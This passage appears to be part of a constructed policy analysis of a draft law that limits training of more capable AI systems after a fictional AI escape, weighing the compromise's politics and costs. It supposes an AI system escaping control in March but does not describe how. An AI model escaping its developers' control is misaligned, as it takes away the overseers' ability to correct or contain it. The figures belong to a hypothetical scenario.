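The draft adds an interim limit that bars developers from training a system substantially more capable than the escaped one without the regulator's approval. When the investigators publish their final report, the regulator has six months to propose a permanent rule, and both houses must vote on it within a further three months, with limited debate. If they reject it or the president vetoes it, the interim limit continues for the ten largest developers and ends for everyone else.

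Supporters of strong limits would get a restriction on the companies most likely to build a dangerous system, and it wouldn't lapse. But they would have to accept that they might lose a vote and that a smaller company might catch up. Critics would get relief for smaller competitors and a decision based on the investigation, but they would have to accept that a mistaken limit might bind the largest companies for years.

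Waiting for approval would also cost companies and their customers money, say $20 billion a year. If the limit prevented one accident like the fictional one every year, it would save only $12 billion and not be worth its cost. If it instead cut the yearly chance of a $1 trillion disaster from 10 to 5 per cent, it would save an average of $50 billion a year, far more than it costs. Whether to accept the compromise therefore depends mostly on how likely a much worse incident is, which lawmakers can't determine from the escape in March.
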